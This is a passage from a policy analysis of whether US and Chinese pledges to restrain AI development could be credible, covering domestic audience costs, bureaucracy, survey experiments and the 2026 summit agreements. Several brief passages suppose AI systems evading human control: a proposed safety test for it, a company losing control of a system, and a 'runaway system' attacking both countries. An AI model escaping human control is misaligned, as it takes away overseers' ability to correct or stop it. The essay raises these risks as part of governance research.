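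But prosecutors also answer to the party, so they would be much more useful against a lazy city government than against a decision by the Politburo. Private environmental groups face a similar limit. They can bring public-interest lawsuits, but Yueduan Wang's *The Legality Trap* (2025) finds that the system favors groups that show loyalty to the state and encourages self-censorship.

### The missing AI law

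As of November 4, 2026, China had no national law devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The legislature had made AI a priority in its 2023 five-year legislative plan, but NPC Observer (2023) cautioned that this did not guarantee that it would consider a law.

Since then, Chinese institutions have expressed varying levels of urgency. In March 2026 the Standing Committee promised only to strengthen its research on AI legislation (CGTN 2026). In May the State Council put faster work on a comprehensive law on its agenda for the year (MLex, *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*, 2026). An NDRC spokesman repeated the call for speed in July (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*), as did another NDRC official on November 3. None of them appears to have set a deadline, just as Labour set none for its promised AI bill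 in Britain.

The legislature can act on AI when the leadership wants it to. In November 2026, it ratified an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Under China's constitution, the legislature's Standing Committee decides whether to join or leave important treaties. Abandoning a treaty with the United States to limit AI training would therefore require a formal vote, though the party could probably arrange one.

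A general AI law would make some kinds of retreat more visible and might give officials clearer grounds to punish a company that ignored safety tests. It is much less clear how far the law would restrain the leadership. Brookings' *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era* (2019) describes Xi as asserting the party's leadership over everything, including law, while valuing the legitimacy that law provides. It notes that the party still goes outside the law to deal with perceived enemies, which makes the state's legal commitments less reliable at home and abroad.

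### Would the bureaucracy defend a limit?

Some rules survive because people's jobs depend on them. A licensing system needs staff to review applications, local offices to inspect companies and consultants to prepare the paperwork. Companies that have already paid to comply may not want newcomers to avoid the same expense. These groups all have reasons to resist repeal, even if they don't care about the promise that led to the rule. Their resistance is not strictly an audience cost, but it could help keep a pledge in force.

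China's one-child policy is perhaps the strongest evidence for this view. Fertility fell below the level needed to replace the population in the early 1990s, and in 2004 a group of Chinese demographers urged the leadership to relax the policy. But the government did not let all couples have a second child until 2016. The family planning bureaucracy had offices throughout the country, local governments collected fines from parents, and officials who missed their birth targets risked their careers. In 2013 the leadership merged the family planning commission with the health ministry and began to relax the policy later that year.

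Many leaders believed that China had too many people, so the bureaucracy was probably not the only reason for the delay in ending the one-child policy. The policy was also more than 30 years old when it ended. A new AI limit would have a much smaller bureaucracy behind it, and some powerful agencies would want to remove it.

The offices that register AI services would not necessarily defend a limit on training. Their work depends on companies releasing products, so a slowdown would leave them with less to do. The NDRC is promoting the use of AI throughout the economy, from mines to disaster relief, and expanding centers where manufacturers and hospitals can try it.

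Beijing could try to build a bureaucracy with an interest in restraint. It might create an agency to license the largest training runs, place the agency's inspectors in every major data center, and base their promotions on finding violations. The agency would probably resist if leaders tried to abandon the pledge and take away its powers. Even if it lost after six months, its resistance would delay the reversal, and a foreign government might notice the dispute before Chinese companies had gained a large lead.

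### Campaigns that Beijing called off

China's treatment of its technology companies after 2020 supports a less hopeful view. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the world's largest. The following year they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power, and had the ride-hailing company Didi removed from app stores. The regulators gained a great deal of power in a short time.

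China's bureaucracy and laws could not keep the campaign against big internet platforms going once the leadership wanted economic growth more. In April 2022, with much of Shanghai locked down, the Politburo promised to finish the "rectification" of the platforms and support their development. By January 2023, a senior central bank official was saying that the work on their financial businesses was basically complete. In February 2025, Xi held a televised meeting with business leaders, including Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma.

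The reversal was only partial. China kept the data protection laws it had passed in 2021 and the stricter competition law of 2022, so regulators could still punish the companies. They mainly became less aggressive in using their powers, a change that no legislature had to approve. The campaign had cost investors enormous sums, but ending it was good for them, and there is no sign that the reversal hurt Xi.

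A smaller case suggests that officials can face more danger for imposing restraint than for abandoning it. On December 22, 2023, China's video game regulator proposed limits on players' spending. Tencent and NetEase, the two largest game companies, lost nearly $80 billion in market value that day. Reuters reported within two weeks that the official who oversaw the game industry had been removed from his post, and in January the proposal disappeared from the regulator's website. An official considering a strict limit on AI training would have reason to fear a similar outcome.

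The evidence mostly suggests that bureaucracies delay the leadership rather than bind it. They are most likely to delay it when a rule is old, supports many jobs and brings in money, and when the leaders are unsure about changing it. An AI slowdown would have few of these advantages at first. It would also threaten investment and growth, and concern about these was the reason for loosening both the energy targets and the campaign against the platforms.

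### Do the rules restrain frontier AI?

A government proves little about its restraint by keeping a rule it wants to keep anyway. The party would want to control what chatbots say about its leaders even if no other country were developing AI, so if it enforces rules on this for ten years, a rival will learn only that it still wants censorship.

China's registration system serves this purpose well. A technical standard issued in 2024 lists 31 risks that companies should test for before they register a generative AI service, including political content that the party forbids, discrimination, privacy violations and inaccurate answers. The list omits the risk that people could lose control of a model. The exemption in the 2023 measures also lets a company train a model of any size internally, as long as it does not offer the model to the Chinese public.

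The approval system did slow some companies down at first. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Beijing accepted a delay in a technology it considered vital, though it did so for political control. The wait for approval seems to have become a much smaller obstacle since. In November 2026 alone, Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu released new models, according to Xinhua's *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026).

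China is also working with other countries on an international standard for the risks of generative AI. Xinhua reports that the standard will address deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models. A company could guard against both dangers without slowing the training of its next model.

The system could still be used for restraint. The CAC already knows which companies offer which models, and companies are used to submitting safety assessments. The CAC could require companies to test whether a model can help build weapons or evade human control, and refuse to register models that fail. The government would also have to end the exemption for laboratories to cover models that companies keep for their own use. If the government then held back a model that Chinese companies and ministries badly wanted while an American competitor moved ahead, a rival would have much better evidence that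 the rule was restraining China.

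## Would a rival government see these costs and rely on them?

Foreigners seem to understand that a leader who backs down from a threat loses support at home. It is much less clear that a rival government would expect anyone to punish a broken AI restraint pledge. If breaking the pledge could bring decisive superiority, the gain would probably exceed any penalty that voters or party colleagues could impose. The AI commitments that the United States and China made in 2026 require far less of either leader, but they are so vague that neither would lose much at home by ignoring them.

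### What foreigners expect

In most experiments on audience costs, participants say how they would judge their own leader. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, instead asked 1,404 Americans how people in a hostile country would judge that country's leader. The participants read a story set in 2035, in which a fictional Country A objected to an American military base in a neighboring country. In some versions, Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing when the Americans stayed. In others, he made no threat and did nothing. The researchers also varied whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship.

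Respondents expected the empty threat to lower the leader's approval by 27 percentage points in the democracy and 30 points in the dictatorship. The threat raised the share of respondents who thought an attack likely by 22 points when a democratic leader made it and by 24 points when a dictator did. Neither difference between the regimes was statistically significant.

The penalties may still differ somewhat. With about 350 people in each group, the 3-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the data are compatible with an expected penalty 7 points larger in a democracy or 13 points larger in a dictatorship. But they do not support the idea that outsiders automatically expect higher audience costs in democracies.

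Respondents may also have overestimated the punishment in both regimes. In Tomz's experiment, an empty threat lowered an American president's approval by 16 points among Americans themselves. His experiment used different scenarios and questions, so the comparison is loose. But a rival that overestimates audience costs will trust pledges it shouldn't.

Asking ordinary people to judge an invented country can show that the idea of an audience cost makes sense to outsiders, but it cannot show what officials in Beijing or Washington believe about each other. Takei and colleagues defend studying ordinary people instead of officials partly on the grounds that samples of officials are usually small and could miss a modest effect. They also cite a study of how people judge resolve, in which members of Israel's parliament mostly reacted as the American public did.

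However, officials know much that the story left out. A Chinese diplomat can read American polls and knows that Trump is in his last term. An American intelligence analyst knows which generals Xi has purged, and would distinguish Xi's China from a dictatorship run by a committee. Respondents also answered a question about approval, which matters less to a dictator than whether anyone can remove him. Even if they were right that his people would think less of him, they may have been wrong to infer that this would restrain him.

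Leaders can also overlook a penalty that is plain to everyone else. John F. Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on television in 1962, which should have made retreat very damaging for him politically. But according to historical work that Takei and colleagues cite, Khrushchev did not seriously consider American domestic politics. They also cite research in which experienced leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. A Chinese leader convinced that Washington wants to hold China back may dismiss an American pledge no matter how many voters support it.

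The experiment covered only threats, and its results may not carry over to pledges of restraint. An American can guess that foreigners would dislike a humiliating retreat by imagining how she would feel about one. But if she read about a foreign leader who broke a promise to limit AI and overtook the United States, she might expect his people to approve.

A rival may also think a government has broken its pledge when it hasn't. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers interpreted AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If an American company secretly exceeded a limit on training, Beijing might therefore assume that the president had approved it, and might not believe him if he said he had been deceived.

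### Why power makes promises harder to believe

A government that leads in AI most needs to reassure its rivals, but its strength makes its promises less convincing. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), explain why using the case of demands backed by force. A strong state is more likely to win a war, so it has less reason to stop after its first demand. The target may then refuse even if it believes the threat, because it expects more demands.

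A survey experiment in March 2018 tested the argument on 1,028 Americans, who read about a crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, threatening trouble if Washington refused and promising peaceful relations if it agreed. The scenario varied which country was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or had pressed for further concessions. Respondents rated the credibility of the threat and of the promise on five-point scales.

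| What respondents read | Belief in China's promise | Belief in China's threat |
|---|---|---|
| China was stronger than the US in the region | 0.21 points lower | 0.45 points higher |
| China had kept its agreement with Vietnam | 0.35 points higher | No significant change |

China's record therefore mattered more to belief in its promise than the military balance did. A strong state with a history of restraint could be more believable than a weaker one without it. But the researchers described only China's public record, not whether anyone in China would punish its leader for breaking the promise. Cebul and colleagues think audience costs are at best an indirect source of credibility for assurances, and note that an earlier formal model of such promises simply assumed that leaders would face them.

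Libya gives rival governments a reason to doubt these costs. Before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his nuclear program in 2003, he sought and received assurances from George W. Bush's administration that the United States would not press for regime change. In 2011, under Bush's successor, Barack Obama, the United States joined a military intervention against him, which Cebul and colleagues describe as arguably reneging. Obama won re-election the following year, and few of his critics at home complained that he had broken his country's word to Gaddafi. North Korea's government, however, said that Libya had been tricked into disarming.

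Breaking a promise can also damage a state's reputation abroad. The 2025 survey experiment on assurances that Patell and Guest cite measured this damage abroad rather than punishment at home. In May 2024, 1,515 Americans read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Some also read that the buildup departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Reading this lowered the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was 5 points and not statistically significant.

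A government that expects to need further AI agreements therefore has some reason to keep the first one. But the penalty may come mainly from rivals. If other countries' citizens react as these Americans did, an American breach would reduce trust in the United States much more among Chinese citizens than among citizens of allied countries, who might welcome a longer American lead. The experiment also found no significant fall in respondents' willingness to work with either government, so people may still want to deal with a state whose promises they no longer believe.

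### When the gain outgrows the penalty

A rival that sees an audience cost still has to judge whether it is large enough to make a government keep its pledge. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* notes that many studies find audience costs, but that there is less evidence that these costs are large enough to commit a state to anything. In its model of military threats, small audience costs allow defenders to bluff, so attackers sometimes test a defender who is serious, and more wars follow. Weak penalties for breaking AI pledges could similarly encourage governments to make pledges they do not mean, which would give rivals less reason to believe the sincere ones.

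Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem" that makes these costs much harder to rely on for advanced AI. A pledge made today has to restrain a government that may later be far more powerful than any government is now. Penalties that look large today could be trivial by then, especially if AI has made the country enormously richer. Patell and Guest suspect that voters might forgive a broken promise to an adversary. Other countries might also have lost their means of retaliating, because states usually punish each other in later dealings, and a dominant state may not need those dealings.

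The earlier worked example shows how quickly this can defeat a pledge. Reneging in that example brought only 10 units, less than the leader's expected loss in both the democracy whose voters wanted restraint (16) and the one-party state with a collective leadership (18). For larger gains, the table shows how likely punishment would have to be, once the breach was discovered, for each pledge to hold.

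| Gain from reneging | Democracy (assumed chance of punishment: 0.4) | One-party state, collective leadership (assumed chance: 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25, so the pledge holds | 0.06, so the pledge holds |
| 20 | 0.50, so it fails | 0.11, so it fails |
| 40 | 1.00, so it fails | 0.22, so it fails |
| 100 | No chance is high enough | 0.56, so it fails |
| 200 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

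If the gain exceeds 40 units, even certain punishment after discovery would not deter the democratic leader, because he can lose only 50 units and has a 20 percent chance of escaping discovery. The leader of the one-party state has more to lose, so he could in principle resist a larger temptation. But to deter him from taking a gain of 100, his colleagues would have to be more than five times as likely to punish him as the example assumes, and Xi's colleagues are probably less able to punish him than those in the example.

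The table holds the chance of punishment steady as the gain rises, which favors the pledge. A leader who had just won his country a decisive advantage would probably be very popular, and he might also be able to use the AI to watch his opponents or win over voters. The penalty could therefore shrink when the gain from breaking the pledge is largest.

Patell and Guest think a country would still lose something by exploiting such an advantage. A country that could outgrow its rivals might prefer their admiration to ruling them by force. But they doubt this alone would make a public promise credible.

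A second difficulty is the "type shift problem". A government's intentions can change because a new leader takes over, or because power changes the leader who made the promise. If each of the next three American presidential elections had a 20 percent chance of producing a leader who would exploit decisive superiority, the chance that none of them would is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. A Chinese official could be certain that the current president was sincere and still think his country had only about an even chance of being safe.

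A leader who stays in office for decades removes some of this uncertainty, but he might change his mind. Nobody has ever held the kind of power that worries Patell and Guest, so a leader's record and his own sincere prediction are both weak evidence of how he would use it.

### Limiting development instead of use

Patell and Guest examine a pledge about how a country uses powerful AI once it has it, and they do not analyze promises not to develop such systems. A pledge to limit development applies earlier, while the rival can still respond and before anyone has a decisive advantage to exploit.

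A government that cheats on a training limit gains only a better chance of superiority, which makes the temptation smaller in most cases. Suppose superiority would be worth 1,000 units to the leader, and one forbidden training run would raise his chance of getting it by 1 percentage point. The run would be worth 10 units to him, so an expected loss of 16 would deter it. If it raised his chance by 5 points, it would be worth 50 units and he would go ahead. Patell and Guest point out that a small lead in AI might compound into a much larger one, so some forbidden runs could be worth a great deal.

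A rival that catches the other side cheating early also keeps more of its leverage. It can resume its own training, withhold chips or look for allies, steps that may not help once the other side is dominant. Voters and party colleagues have more time to act too.

However, cheating on development is easier to hide than cheating on use. Everyone would notice a country using AI to threaten another's survival, whereas a secret training run looks from outside like any other data center work. If secrecy cut the leader's expected loss to 6 units, as in the earlier example, he would go ahead even with the run worth 10. A development pledge thus requires less punishment from the domestic audience than a pledge about use, but it depends much more on inspection.

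### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest qualify their pessimism by arguing that a rival may not need complete reassurance. The rival may doubt that AI can bring decisive superiority, that the United States will achieve it first, or that Americans would exploit it. It may also expect any American advantage to be temporary. A pledge could then prevent a war by making the rival somewhat less afraid, and it would need to last only until the balance of power changed again.

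In a hypothetical case, China puts the chance that decisive superiority is possible at 30 percent, the chance that the United States would get it first at 50 percent, and the chance that it would then threaten China's survival at 40 percent. The overall danger is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 percent. If China would start a preventive war only above 5 percent, a pledge that lowered the last figure from 40 to 30 percent would be enough to prevent one, because the overall danger would fall to 4.5 percent. An audience cost could produce that reduction even if it deterred only some possible presidents.

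This argument is much weaker for a mutual slowdown. A preventive war against a nuclear power would be catastrophic, so a government needs to be very frightened before it starts one. Continuing to train AI models would do it far less harm and may bring economic benefits. A Chinese government that was reassured enough not to attack could still think a 4.5 percent danger was ample reason to keep racing.

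Regular talks might help with the remaining doubts. Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone can make without losing anything. But repeated meetings can show whether a government's aims are changing and whether the other side believes its promises. Each government could also use them to learn who in the other country would object to a broken pledge. This depends on who attends, because a computer scientist can explain what a safety test involves but may not know who would punish the president for skipping it. When the United States and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the American team consisted of technical experts, while China's included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

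Governments could also rely less on anger at home. Patell and Guest raise the possibility of an escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. The penalty would not depend on voters caring about a foreign adversary, but it would have to be enormous to match the gains from dominance. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* suggests that a government could use a law to commit itself to visible actions in specified circumstances, while staying free to decide later whether to fight. Applied to AI, such a law might leave the president free to approve training runs above an agreed size but require him to publish a notice each time he did.

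### What Washington and Beijing promised in September

Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a commitment that both governments put in writing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes the White House's fact sheet. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page statement.

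| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
| Talks | A dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI", to meet by November | A dialogue on AI, scheduled for November |
| What counts as an incident | Unclear | No details reported |
| Limits on AI development | None reported | None reported |

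The two accounts agree on the main points, so neither leader could easily deny having made the promise. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the name "SI", which stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. But "superintelligence" usually has a narrower meaning, so a government that wanted to keep an embarrassing accident quiet could later argue that the promise did not cover ordinary AI systems.

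A promise to communicate doesn't limit, slow or test anything, so it is not a restraint pledge in the full sense. It also leaves voters without a clear breach to punish. Berkowitz notes that it is uncertain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company lost control of an AI system for two days and the administration did not inform Beijing. Officials could say that the incident was too minor to report, and nobody could prove them wrong from the text of the agreement.

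Even a clear breach would probably not hurt Trump much, since he cannot run again. A Democratic House could hold hearings from January 2027, but its members would find it easier to attack him over the accident than for failing to make a phone call.

Xi has shown that a Chinese leader can ignore a crisis hotline. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries had set up telephone links for such moments years earlier. There is no sign that anyone in China blamed Xi for the refusal, and answering quickly might have looked weaker at home.

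The channel could still work without audience costs, because when both sides are frightened, neither gains much by ignoring it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when each wanted to keep the other from misreading its movements. An AI channel might be useful in the same way if a runaway system attacked both countries, but it would be less reliable if one country had caused the incident and wanted to hide it.

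### The November statement on military AI

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither government appears to have published a text of this agreement. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work.

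Bessent himself described the promise in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the attack would violate the first version but not the second. An American journalist who discovered this could not say whether the president had broken his word.

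The Chinese public would have even less basis for holding Xi to a pledge. An American official's description on American television is not a commitment Xi has made to his own people, so they have no reason to feel betrayed if he ignores it. Xi did call in Shenzhen for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But almost any weapon with a human commander somewhere above it could count as being under human control.

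An earlier agreement was narrower and clearer. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The American account of the meeting, archived by the American Presidency Project, also lists AI risks among the subjects on which the two governments had tried to cooperate since 2023. But Biden left office two months after the meeting, and his successor had not made the promise.

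Neither leader has much reason to break these promises now. Generals in both countries want to keep control of their forces, and a machine that started a war by mistake would endanger the leader who had allowed it. Americans would be furious about such a war whether or not Trump had promised Xi anything, so the penalty would be almost entirely a policy cost. A rival can probably rely on this shared interest for now, but that would be less safe if autonomous weapons became so much faster than human commanders that waiting for a person meant losing.

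Trump has also made public commitments against restraint. He has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, as Berkowitz notes, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. Any audience cost would therefore work against restraint, as when he repealed Biden's order, and Chinese officials who follow American politics would have reason to doubt that he would agree to a slowdown.

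Chinese officials would also have noticed that, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, and that American companies had to keep their lead. A country can race to build better AI and still keep humans in charge of its weapons, so the two positions are compatible. But Beijing can see from them that Washington has offered restraint only where it does not threaten that lead.

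Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make both commitments harder to ignore by publishing the same text in English and Chinese, with a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, and a list of the military decisions that a human must make. Voters might still not care, and Xi's colleagues might still keep quiet, but a journalist, a legislator or a foreign government could then tell when either leader had broken his promise.
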